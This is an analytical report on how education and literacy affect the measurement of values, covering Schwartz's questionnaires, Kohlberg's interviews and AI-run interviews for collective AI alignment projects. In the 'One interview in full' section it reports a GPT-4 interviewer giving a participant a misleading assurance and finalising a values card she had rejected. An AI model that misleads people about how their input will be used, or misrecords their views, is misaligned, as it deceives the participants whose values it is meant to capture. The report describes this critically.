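Rating questionnaires have a related problem, because some people give high ratings to everything. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, recommends adjusting for each person's average rating, for example by subtracting it from every answer. Suppose one respondent gives tradition a 5 and averages 5 across all items, while another gives it a 4 but averages 3. In the raw ratings, the first respondent appears to care more about tradition. After subtraction the scores are 0 and +1, so tradition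 ranks higher among the second respondent's own values. This corrects for a tendency to rate everything high, but not for answers from people who didn't understand the items.

### Schwartz's two questionnaires

Shalom Schwartz has built both an abstract questionnaire and a concrete one to measure his ten basic values. The abstract one, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 57 terms, such as "social justice", each with a few words of explanation. Respondents must first read through a list and pick out the values that matter most and least to them. They then rate each term as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 for something opposed to their values to 7 for something of supreme importance. Four points on the scale have no label.

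Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, acknowledges that this method assumes people have already put their values into abstract terms and can report them accurately. People with little or no education had trouble with the task. In South Africa and Uganda, the survey results matched poorly with the pattern that Schwartz's theory predicts.

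Schwartz and his colleagues then designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which never mentions values. Each item describes a person, and respondents choose from six labelled options to say how much that person is like them. The abstract term "protecting the environment" became "He strongly believes that people should care for nature", and "pleasure" became a description of a man who cares about doing things he enjoys. The team simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. Respondents only need to recognise their own values in somebody else. Bourdieu had similarly suggested showing poll respondents positions that known groups had already taken and letting them place themselves.

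Schwartz tests a questionnaire by mapping its items, placing those that people rate similarly close together. If the theory holds, the items form ten distinct regions in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as tradition and stimulation, roughly opposite.

| | Value Survey | 40-item portraits | Revised portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 57 | 40 | 57 |
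| Form of each item | Abstract term | Two sentences | One sentence |
| Usual completion time | 10–20 minutes | 4–8 minutes | 4–8 minutes |
| Average reliability | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Samples in which all ten values were distinct | 30% | 44% | 80% |

Reliability measures how consistently people answer the items meant to capture one value, with 1 as the maximum. All three questionnaires went mostly to samples of 150 to 300 people in both richer and poorer countries, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The first set of portraits improved reliability only modestly. The revised version, with shorter items that each made a single point, was much more reliable. Schwartz had also refined the underlying theory by then, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the new format.

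The most relevant evidence comes from groups for which the abstract survey had worked poorly. In *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues used the portraits with 3,210 people in South Africa, 5,867 in Italy and a sample of Ugandan girls. Among Black South Africans and the Ugandan girls, responses still did not clearly separate a few of the values, but the expected pattern was much clearer than with the abstract survey.

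The improvement with new wording is strong evidence against reading the earlier failures as proof that Schwartz's ten values were a Western scheme that didn't apply there. New wording could hardly bring out a pattern that people's values lacked. The improvement doesn't show that the ten values cover everything those people care about. Schwartz reports that researchers in 18 countries added local values they thought were missing, and that each of these fitted one of the existing ten. But the researchers who chose the additions were highly educated, so they may have missed values that matter to people with less schooling.

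The portraits have not removed the problem everywhere. Strack and Dobewall, in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, analysed four rounds of the European Social Survey from 33 countries. Even after they separated agreement bias from the pattern of values, the values in the less developed countries formed a flattened ellipse rather than the expected circle. People there may organise their values differently, or the portraits may suit some populations better than others.

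A German study looked at schooling directly. Steinmetz, Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Testing measurement invariance using multigroup CFA*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,677 people and compared three levels of education. They treated each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = τ + λ × value + error

The loading, λ, is how strongly answers to an item reflect the underlying value. If λ is much smaller for people with less schooling, their answers reflect their values only weakly. The intercept, τ, reflects any tendency of a group to rate the item higher or lower than its values would imply. If τ differs, two groups with identical values will give different average answers.

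Steinmetz and colleagues expected less-educated people to answer more randomly and to show weaker loadings. Instead, the loadings were equal across all three education groups, and random error was larger among the less educated on only about a quarter of the items. However, the intercepts for four of the ten values, including tradition, differed too much for a strict comparison with the most educated group.

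The groups still differed where the comparison was sound. On a scale from 1 to 4, security averaged 3.37 in the two less-educated groups and 3.10 in the most educated, while conformity averaged 3.16 and 2.93 respectively. A poor questionnaire can therefore distort the recorded values of people with less schooling and still not fully explain why they differ from those of other people. The German result is limited, though, because even the least-educated group had finished lower secondary school.

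### Kohlberg's moral interviews

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg interviewed people instead of having them tick boxes. He began with 72 boys in Chicago (Crain, 1985, *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*). In his most famous story, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The interviewer asks what Heinz should do and why. The score depends on the reasons, so two boys who both say Heinz should steal the drug can receive very different scores.

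Edwards's *Rationality, Culture, and the Construction of "Ethical Discourse"* (1985) sets out the six stages in which Kohlberg arranged the reasons. At Stage 1, people obey to avoid punishment, and at Stage 2 they serve their own interests through fair exchange. At Stage 3, they try to live up to what others expect of a daughter, a brother or a friend. At Stage 4, they aim to uphold the law and social institutions. At Stage 5, they appeal to individual rights and a social contract, and at Stage 6 to universal ethical principles.

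The anthropologist Richard Shweder objected that the method measures the ability to put moral thinking into words. He argued that much of what people know about right and wrong is tacit and appears in what they do. Edwards accepted that tacit knowledge matters, but in her fieldwork in Kenya she had found people of all ages, ethnic groups and walks of life keen to discuss moral dilemmas. She concluded that reflecting aloud on such questions doesn't depend on formal education.

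One dilemma, written for Kenya, worked especially well. A man named Daniel finished secondary school because his brother paid the fees. Years later the brother has an accident and can't work, and Daniel's parents tell him to pay the school fees for his brother's child. Daniel can't afford fees for both that child and his own son, and his wife wants their son to come first. Edwards recalls people calling it a very hard question and asking for a minute to think.

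Her experience shows that unschooled people can take part in such interviews, but not whether the scoring treats them fairly. Suppose two people say Daniel should pay for his brother's child. One explains that a man can't abandon the brother who educated him. The other explains that the custom of helping relatives through school would collapse if people ignored their debts. By Edwards's summary, the first reason resembles Stage 3 and the second Stage 4, although both speakers may care equally about the obligation.

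Scores varied with the kind of community people lived in. Harkness, Edwards and Super (1981) noted that several studies outside the West had found no Stage 5 or 6 reasoning, and nobody who reasoned mainly at Stage 4, among traditional adults in small communities where everyone knows everyone. In 1985 the psychologist John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. He found the lower stages almost everywhere. Reasoning at or near Stage 5 appeared in most urban and middle-class samples, Western or not, but in none from tribal or village communities.

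Kohlberg's supporters could say that the interviews had found a real difference. They think people reach the higher stages through mental development and experience of taking other people's perspectives. Someone who rarely deals with courts, elections or large organisations has fewer occasions to reason about them. The stages also seem to come in the same order across cultures, though people move through them at different speeds, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory*. Boyes and Walker likewise concluded in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory* (1988) that the available data met the criteria for a strict stage model.

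Snarey's strongest evidence on the other side came from individual answers that scorers had found hard to classify. People on Israeli kibbutzim, for example, argued from principles of equality and collective solidarity. The scoring manual was based mainly on American interviews, and scorers using it recognised principled reasoning more readily when it appealed to individual rights.

The order of the stages is weak evidence in this dispute, because a scale can track children's development well and still misplace some adults at the highest stages. The kibbutz answers are stronger evidence, since the transcripts contained principled arguments that the scoring system did not handle well, but they don't show how much of the gap this explains. To find out, scorers who knew the communities would need to re-mark the interviews without knowing who had given each answer. Judging the dispute by Kohlberg's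 scale alone would be too generous to him, but some real difference in experience of institutions probably remains.

### Hypothetical questions and white bears

Kohlberg's interviews also depend on people answering from the facts in the story and ignoring everything else, a convention that schools teach early. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, many of whom could not read, and found people who didn't follow this convention. In one problem, described in his book *Cognitive Development* (published in English in 1976), he told them that all bears in the snowy Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there were. Many declined to draw the conclusion. One man replied that he had only ever seen a black bear, and that each place has its own animals.

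Luria also showed people a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which one didn't belong. Many villagers refused to remove the log, because the tools were no use without it. People with even a little schooling usually solved both kinds of problem. Luria concluded that schooling and collective work had changed how people thought. But the people with schooling were also mostly younger and active in running the new collective farms, so he couldn't isolate the effect of school.

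The American psychologist Sylvia Scribner offered a different explanation after giving similar problems to villagers in Liberia and recording their reasons as well as their answers. People who justified their answer from the facts in the problem nearly always got it right, whether or not they had been to school. Most errors came from people who answered from their own experience. They could reason logically, but had not adopted the rule of accepting a stranger's premises for the sake of argument. If schooling had created the ability to reason, unschooled people who did follow that rule should also have answered incorrectly.

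Scribner and Michael Cole then separated schooling from literacy, which usually go together. Among the Vai people of Liberia, some men read and write a local script that they learn informally from friends and relatives. Others learn Arabic in religious schools or English in Western-style schools. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole report that knowing the Vai script brought few general gains on reasoning tasks, although it helped with skills close to its everyday use, such as writing letters. Western-style schooling had its most consistent effect on how well people explained their answers.

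That finding is a problem for projects that screen participants only for reading ability. A person can read every word of a prompt and still be unused to explaining a choice to someone who already knows what they chose. In OpenAI's study, participants had to explain each ranking. A project that gives more attention to the fullest explanations will therefore favour people with more schooling, even when all the participants can read and made the same choices.

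### What a fairer task would look like

Anyone who accepts this evidence would start by replacing abstract terms with people, choices or events that participants can picture. The example of Daniel's school fees worked in Kenya because the conflict was familiar. But answers to a concrete question can also reflect temporary circumstances. Schwartz describes research on a short questionnaire that sorts people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" according to the goals they choose for their country. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. The portraits partly avoid this problem because they describe what a person cares about without tying it to a particular policy or event.

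Sentences should be short and make one point each, as in Schwartz's revised portraits. Designers can test them on people with little schooling and rewrite them until those people understand them. A project that uses statements can include the opposite of each one, or make participants choose between the two, so that a habit of agreeing isn't counted as support.

Spoken questions and answers would spare participants much of the reading and all of the typing. They would also let an interviewer, human or AI, follow up on a short answer. But speaking can be less private, and people may hide unpopular views from a person in the room, as Berinsky's work on school integration suggests. Offering both speech and writing would help, as long as the project doesn't treat longer answers as better.

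Hypothetical questions are the hardest to replace because many decisions about AI concern situations that have not happened yet. Where possible, an interviewer can ask about a choice the participant has faced, such as whether to tell a relative a painful truth. Where the situation has to be imaginary, the interviewer can explain that the story is made up and that the participant should take its facts as given. Scribner's results suggest that many people who seem unable to answer such questions need only that explanation.

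## The view that AI interviewers make taking part easier

Someone who misreads a question on a survey form gets no help, and nobody asks the person who types "respect in the family" what they mean. Advocates of AI interviewers think language models can now provide that help cheaply enough for everyone to have it. A model can rephrase a question, ask for an example, wait for an answer and accept speech instead of typing. Anthropic's tool also interviews participants in their own language.

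Part of the case for this view comes from research on human interviewers that predates AI. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which interviewers could depart from their script. When interviewers and respondents could both ask for clarification, respondents misunderstood fewer questions and gave more detailed answers, which researchers could categorize more accurately.

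Advocates can also point out that many of the people Anthropic interviewed in December 2025 praised AI's patience and lack of judgment. Someone who fears looking foolish in front of a stranger might well tell an AI interviewer more. A tradesworker with a learning disorder reported that AI could "read past" it, and a former butcher who had hardly touched a computer before was using AI to build a business. But both already used chatbots, so their experiences can't show how an AI interviewer would work for people who don't.

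### From a slogan to a values card

In Moral Graph Elicitation, a method devised by Klingefjord and colleagues, a chatbot running on GPT-4 interviews participants about their values. Participants first choose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The chatbot then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider when it replies.

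People usually offer goals, rules and slogans first, so the chatbot has four kinds of follow-up question to find out what they attend to when making a choice. It usually begins by asking what the person attends to when choosing by the value they have just described. If the person has offered a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If the person can't answer, it can ask for a story about a time they lived by the value. If no story comes to mind, it can ask about someone they admire and what that person would attend to.

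The last two questions are concrete, like the portraits that worked better than abstract terms in Schwartz's research. But the chatbot asks them only after the participant has struggled with a more abstract question. Starting with the story might work better for people with little schooling.

Once the chatbot has a list of things the person attends to, it checks that the person values them for their own sake. A second set of instructions then turns the list into a values card, with a title, a short summary and a few lines on what to look for. For example, under a card called "Igniting Curiosity", ChatGPT should look for moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied.

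Before a participant sees the card, the software compares it with cards from earlier interviews. If one appears to express the same value, the participant sees that card instead and is asked how well it fits. The researchers need this step to find out which values people share. The 500 participants in their trial ended up with 85 distinct cards, so most people shared a card that came from someone else's interview. When the researchers checked, 95% felt the shared card represented them well. Still, the step burdens people who find it hard to describe their values, because they have to notice what is missing from another person's description.

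### One interview in full

Klingefjord and colleagues publish the transcript of an interview that began with one of the most ideological answers they received. The participant wrote that a girl considering an abortion should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she repeated the commandment against killing. It then asked about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She recalled thinking she was pregnant in college and admitted that she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. In later answers, she described how frightened she had been and how she had since learned to think about other people's feelings.

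In answering the follow-up questions, she described an experience that explained her opening statement, which is what advocates of AI interviewers hope for. A form with one text box would have captured only that statement.

The card, titled "Religious Adherence", was less successful. It instructed ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted this only for Christians, because encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users and asked whether she was satisfied. She said no. When it asked again, this time about her own conversations with ChatGPT, she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

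The card therefore included support for other religions, which she had rejected three times, and left out the concern for other people's feelings that she had described. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, because the researchers were collecting cards to shape a model that many people would use. She was unusually persistent. A less confident participant might have accepted the card the first time, and the transcript would then have shown no sign of a problem.

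### What the trial of 500 Americans measured

The trial's results were very good on the measures the researchers chose. Of the 500 participants, 97% arrived at a values card and 89.1% felt well represented. About 70% agreed they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% agreed they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran two comparison studies on Polis, the statement-voting platform, with 300 people each. The AI interview scored higher on every relevant question.

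The researchers had a language model rate how ideological each person's first message was, and found no link between that rating and how well people felt the finished process expressed what they cared about. This suggests that the interview can also work for people who begin with slogans rather than carefully reasoned principles.

But answering in slogans is not a sign of little schooling, and the trial offers no direct evidence about education. The researchers recruited through Prolific and matched participants to the American population on age, sex and political affiliation. They report neither how much education participants had nor how the results varied with it. A sample can match the country on all three and still consist largely of graduates. The trial was also confined to the United States, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how well the interview would work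 in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China.

### Whether a "yes" means the summary is right

The approval figures depend on people objecting when a card is wrong. An experiment by Barari and colleagues at the research organisation NORC gives some reason to doubt that people do object. In July 2024, 1,800 Americans completed a typed survey about their job, their preferred news source, the economy and the country's most important problem. Unlike the other trials in this section, this one matched its sample to the adult population on education as well as age and gender.

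The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions. The first was an ordinary survey. In the second, a chatbot sorted each open answer into a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. Human coders later judged the chatbot's categories on a sample of 100 answers to each question.

| Topic of the answer | Chatbot's categories that respondents confirmed | Chatbot's categories that coders agreed with |
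|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

When respondents could reject every category, they did so less than 5% of the time, while the coders found that no category fitted 10% to 40% of the answers. Barari and colleagues conclude that many respondents were simply agreeing with the chatbot. The coders were probably wrong in some cases, since respondents know what they meant.

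Narayan and Krosnick found that people with less education are more inclined to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Asking participants to check a summary for errors may therefore protect these people's answers least. The same tendency probably makes the 89.1% and 95% approval figures for Moral Graph Elicitation somewhat too high. Projects could discourage habitual agreement, for example by showing participants two different cards and asking which fits them better, or by asking which line of a card fits them worst.

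In the third version of the survey, the chatbot could ask one follow-up question after each open answer, usually to get more detail. Coders who didn't know which version a respondent had taken judged the resulting answers about national issues and the economy to be more specific and better explained, but not more long-winded. Respondents had a slightly worse experience of the survey, however.

This is good evidence that a follow-up question improves the average answer. The article's main results don't show whether it helps the people who most need help, because they are averages for the whole sample, with subgroup comparisons left to an appendix. The chatbot asked a follow-up after at least 96% of answers, so it wasn't targeting people who had struggled. An average can also rise while the gap between groups widens. If follow-ups raised the share of specific answers from 60% to 80% among graduates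 and from 40% to 50% among everyone else, the gap would grow from 20 points to 30.

### Eighty thousand volunteers

Anthropic's study of December 2025 used AI interviewers to conduct 80,508 interviews in 159 countries and 70 languages. That is probably more interviews than in any earlier study based on open interviews. Everyone got the same main questions, beginning with what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand.

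The interviewer's follow-up questions often changed what the study recorded. Many people first spoke about being more productive, and mentioned something else only when the interviewer asked what that would make possible for them. An office worker in Colombia said that working more efficiently had left time to cook with their mother. A questionnaire would probably have counted that person as wanting to get more work done.

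The Claude users who accepted the invitation were spread very unevenly.

| Region | Interviews (approximate) | Share of all interviews |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 | 29% |
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 19% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 12% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 11% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 10% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 6% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 4% |
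| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 2% |
| Middle East | 2,000 | 2% |
| Oceania | 2,000 | 2% |
| North Africa | 1,000 | 1% |

South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have about 40% of the world's people but supplied about 9% of the interviews. Central Asia supplied fewer than 500, although the study gives separate percentages for the region. Being able to interview people in 70 languages evidently doesn't ensure that speakers of those languages take part. Participants needed an account first, and account holders were probably not typical of their countries.

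Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It says the participants were active users who had already found AI valuable enough to keep using, and were probably early adopters. It also notes that the interview asked about hopes before concerns, so people may have focused on the positive and put less effort into later answers.

About 18% of participants in sub-Saharan Africa and 17% in South Asia expressed no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America and 9% in Western Europe. In Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, those who did have concerns were less likely to mention abstract ones, such as governance or the loss of meaning. Anthropic suggests that people in poorer countries are more positive about AI because they may see new technology as a way to get ahead, and may not yet have seen AI affect jobs around them.

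These explanations are plausible, but a recording gap would produce the same pattern. To learn about people's concerns, the AI interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their vision or what they value. Abstract, hypothetical questions like this favour people with more schooling. Someone answering in a second language might also mention only one worry when they would have mentioned three in their first. The main report breaks its results down by region and occupation, but not by education or language, so readers can't tell these explanations apart. Comparing people in the same country who took the interview in different languages would be a start, although those groups would differ in other ways too.

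### Speaking and typing

Most AI interviews have relied on typing, which is a problem for a method meant to help people who find writing hard. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues tested speech as an alternative in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026). In autumn 2025 they recruited people in Germany from two online panels for an interview about migration policy and then a standard questionnaire on the same subject. They randomly assigned 1,039 people to a spoken interview, a typed one or a choice between the two.

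People who spoke produced an average of 609 words, compared with 300 for people who typed, and took less time. They also used simpler language. After about the tenth exchange, answers shortened much more in the typed interviews than in the spoken ones, which suggests that typing tired people out. Speech may not contain twice as much content, because people repeat themselves when they talk, but a project that asks participants to explain their values at length would clearly get more explanation from it.

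People who used speech also reported more trouble. About 44% had at least a small problem giving answers, compared with 21% of those who typed. When people could choose, 249 of 346 chose to type. Those who chose speech were very positive about it and strongly preferred the AI interview to the questionnaire, but people assigned to speech were less enthusiastic. Wuttke and colleagues conclude that projects should offer both. They also warn that the two versions used different models and interfaces, so the differences can't be attributed to speech alone.

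The interviews did record things that the questionnaire missed. On an 11-point scale from making immigration easier to restricting it, supporters of the centre-left SPD averaged 5.2 and supporters of the pro-business FDP about 6.5. These scores are fairly close, but the two groups thought about immigration differently. Social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about, but only 9% for FDP supporters. Most participants also felt that the conversation let them express their views better than the questionnaire did. Even so, many would prefer the questionnaire next time, especially those who had typed their interview answers.

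The comparison didn't cover education or language, because the questionnaire didn't ask about schooling and every interview was in German. Panel members are also used to online surveys, and Wuttke and colleagues call for a repeat of the study among people less familiar with digital technology. Expert interviewers may be a tougher comparison than a form. In the earlier studies they review, AI interviewers did about as well as student interviewers, but experts collected richer answers. If a project risks missing a small group, a skilled human interviewer may still be worth the cost.

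An AI interviewer's patience also depends on how its designers set it up. In an early test, some people found that the voice interviewer cut in while they were still thinking, and the researchers had to change its timing. This fault would most affect people who need longer to find their words, perhaps because they are using a second language. When the team tried GPT-5, then new, with instructions written for an older model, the interviewer lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so the team went back to the older model. Today's models are much more capable, but a project that switches to one still has to test its interviewer again, preferably with the people it most wants to reach.

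### The people who didn't finish

Wuttke and colleagues assigned 1,039 people to an interview, but only 571 were left in the final analysis. About a quarter of those assigned were excluded because the researchers could not match an interview to their questionnaire. The matching relied on participants copying a code into the interview window, and confusion about the code was a common complaint. Some people may therefore have given a complete interview and been left out of the results because they mistyped the code. The researchers note that automatic matching would solve this.

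The rest left early or gave fewer than five replies. They were concentrated among people assigned to speech without a choice. Overall, 217 of the 414 people in the speech group (52%) reached the final analysis, compared with 354 of 625 (57%) for typing. The difference is modest, but the speech figure includes people who chose to speak as well as those assigned to it. A project that required everyone to speak in order to help poor writers could lose other participants.

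The favourable ratings of AI interviewers come mostly from people who completed an interview. Klingefjord and colleagues asked their participants for ratings afterwards. In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, 195 people, about one in ten of those who started, left partway through and never reached the final questions about their experience. Ratings from people who finished are not evidence of how satisfied the others were. If some people give up because an interview is too hard for them, the average rating may even rise, since the least satisfied people don't answer.

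Suppose 1,000 graduates and 1,000 people without degrees start an AI interview, and 900 of the graduates finish but only 500 of the others do. In both groups, 90% of those who finish feel well represented, so the project could truthfully report 90% satisfaction regardless of education. But of those who started, 81% of graduates and only 45% of people without degrees finished the interview and felt well represented.

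## The view that the method of combining answers matters more than the mix of participants

Even if an interviewer recorded every participant's values perfectly, a project would still have to turn hundreds of value statements into one set of instructions for a chatbot. According to the aggregation view, this step matters more than recruitment, and a fair result need not mirror the population. Klingefjord and colleagues use Wikipedia as one model. Its editors are not a cross-section of humanity, but they can correct and improve each other's work. A project could likewise arrive at values that most people would accept if its procedure selects those that are well considered or broadly supported.

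Klingefjord and colleagues give two reasons for not simply counting votes. People often disagree about values because they live in different circumstances, and an average hides which value suits which circumstance. People also learn, and counting votes gives no weight to what they have learned. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that preference rankings leave out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks it below, the rankings make a reasoned disagreement look like a difference in taste. Edelman and colleagues want projects to record values in a form that keeps the reasons, though they concede this approach is still mostly theoretical. Edelman, Klingefjord and Lowe worked on both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first.

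### How the moral graph ranks values

In Moral Graph Elicitation, participants who have finished their own values cards judge which of two cards is wiser in a given context, such as advising someone in distress. Klingefjord and colleagues call a value wiser if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other value, because the wiser one clarifies what was important about the other or balances the other with something else that matters.

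Few people could apply that definition to two bare lists, so GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one value to the other. The story first names something both values are about, then explains what the person learned. In one story, a person who valued discipline realises that the aim had always been a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can be a better way to reach it. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second. The 85 cards from the trial of 500 Americans, joined by 100 arrows, form the moral graph.

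To get a ranking from the arrows, the researchers use PageRank, a method that Google's founders developed for web pages. A card gains from every card it beats, and gains more if the beaten card has itself beaten others. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone to name the best person they know, then following the referrals from person to person. In its usual form, the calculation is:

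score = (1 − d) / N + d × (total of the shares received)

N is the number of cards, and d is normally 0.85. Each card divides its score equally among the cards that participants judged wiser than it. If they judged no other card wiser, the card divides its score among all the cards. A computer repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

### Whether experience rises to the top

The main evidence for this method comes from the question about abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues used a language model to find interviews in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. It found 60, in which participants expressed 20 values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of these interviews, or about 13. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results, but it slipped slightly when they counted only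 direct votes. Nobody had labelled these women as experts or given their votes extra weight.

If the method generally worked this way, a few people with relevant experience and little schooling could shape the result even in a sample of mostly graduates. But this is one value in one trial, and 78% of the 60 interviews led to other values. Informed Autonomy may also have risen for reasons unrelated to experience. It plausibly resembles the advice chatbots already give, and a chatbot model wrote the stories that participants based their judgements on. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people.

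The woman whose interview produced the "Religious Adherence" card probably belonged to the 60, but her card did not win despite her experience. The winning card in her part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", an instruction for ChatGPT to consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of conscience.

The researchers showed participants their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their card's position was fair. This counts in the method's favour, since people who lose a vote often resent the outcome, but the figure has the same weakness as the trial's other approval ratings.

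### A skewed sample and a better-worded card

PageRank can magnify a small skew. In a hypothetical population, half the people are graduates. A project has two main cards, "Family Duty" and "Personal Growth", and three minor cards. Family Duty has beaten two of the minor cards, and Personal Growth has beaten the third. Participants must now choose between the two main cards. Family Duty seems wiser to 70% of non-graduates and 40% of graduates.

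| Participants | Share who judge Family Duty wiser | Score of Family Duty | Score of Personal Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% graduates | 55% | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 80% graduates | 46% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 50% graduates, Personal Growth better worded | 48% | 0.27 | 0.42 |

In the first row, each minor card scores 0.11. Personal Growth starts from the same base and receives 85% of one minor card's score, for a total of 0.20. Family Duty also receives 85% of the scores of two minor cards and of Personal Growth, for a total of 0.47. In the second row, the surplus of graduates reverses only the arrow between Personal Growth and Family Duty. Personal Growth now receives most of what Family Duty gained from its own wins, and its score doubles.

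The third row has a perfectly representative sample, but seven in every hundred participants switch to Personal Growth because its wording is clearer and more appealing. The result is distorted exactly as much as in the second row, but better recruitment would correct only the second.

Klingefjord and colleagues have a partial answer, since GPT-4 writes every card in the same format and voters never see a participant's poor spelling or grammar. But GPT-4 has only what the participant told it, so a hesitant interview may lead to a vague card. And because participants can share a card, whoever expresses a value first has the most influence on its wording. Researchers could measure the effect of wording by writing a plain and a polished version of the same value and testing whether the polished one wins more comparisons.

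### Looking for agreement on Polis

Collective Constitutional AI selects statements for broad agreement. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults as a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. Participants also had to report that they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news articles about it in the past four months. The researchers added these conditions because pilot studies without them had attracted more spam. They assumed the effect on the sample would be small, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That seems optimistic, because many people who have heard of a product never read about it or discuss it, and those who do probably have more schooling on average.

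On Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants could add their own after casting 30 votes, and they wrote 1,127. The researchers then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or "too badly phrased to be understood", which left 275. Where possible, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." Most of the removed statements were presumably duplicates or nonsense, but deleting badly phrased ones penalises people who write poorly, whatever their values.

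The software places participants who voted alike close together on a map, then divides the map into opinion groups. In this study it found two. Each statement's score is the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing list of principles for its models. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85% support in both groups.

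Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine areas tested, so public input need not make a model worse. But the researchers did not break the votes down by demographic group, citing privacy and ethical concerns, so their results can't show whether participants with less schooling supported the principles that won.

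### When a small group can block a statement

The multiplied score protects minorities better than a majority vote does. A statement with 80% support in one opinion group and 20% in another would win a majority vote if the first group were larger, but its multiplied score would be 0.16 out of a possible 1.

| Sample | Overall support | Multiplied score |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of equal size | 50% | 0.16 |
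| Groups of 90% and 10%, both detected | 74% | 0.16 |
| Groups of 98% and 2%, the second undetected | 79% | 0.79 |

In the second row, the smaller group makes up a tenth of the sample but has as much influence as it would if it made up half. Researchers don't have to weight anyone's answers or know the group's true size. This is an advantage over methods that depend on census figures, and it supports the claim that a good rule for combining answers can make up for uneven recruitment.

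The protection ends abruptly when a group is too small for the software to detect. In a sample of 1,000, the 2% in the third row are 20 people, and the software would probably put them in the larger group. The statement would then score about 0.8 and pass Huang and colleagues' cut-off.

People with less schooling may not form their own opinion group, because the software groups people by their votes. Suppose they make up 10% of each of two opinion groups, and 30% of them support a statement that 95% of everyone else supports. Support in each group is then 88.5%, and the statement passes with a score of 0.78. In a third group of their own, they would have lowered the score to 0.27. A habit of agreeing can also hide dissent. If half of those who would otherwise withhold support agree out of politeness, support in a dissenting group rises from 20% to 60%, and the score in the first two rows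 of the table triples to 0.48.

Even a group the software detects can only block statements. A value with 80% support in the small group and 20% in the large one also scores 0.16, so it fails. Anyone who cares mainly about preventing offensive instructions may accept that, but the rule does not help a community that wants the chatbot to do something for it.

### Sanders and Young on educated speech

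Political theorists had a similar dispute about public discussion long before the public was consulted about chatbots. Supporters of deliberation, in which citizens try to persuade one another with reasons, hoped that the better argument would win regardless of who made it. In *Against Deliberation*, the American political scientist Lynn Sanders (1997) replied that some people are better at sounding reasonable and more likely to get a hearing, and that discussion can't create the equality it depends on. She wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to win an argument.

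The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that theorists who restrict discussion to critical argument "assume a cultural bias" (quoted in The Evergreen State College's *Norms of deliberation as culturally specific*). Kim's *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* cites her related point that the usual norms privilege formal and general speech. Young wanted to add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to argument, according to The Evergreen State College's *Elements of communicative democracy*. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, she also challenged the idea that citizens should set aside their particular loyalties and look for what they have in common. Multiplying support across groups has much the same effect as that search for common ground, since only answers that every group supports score well.

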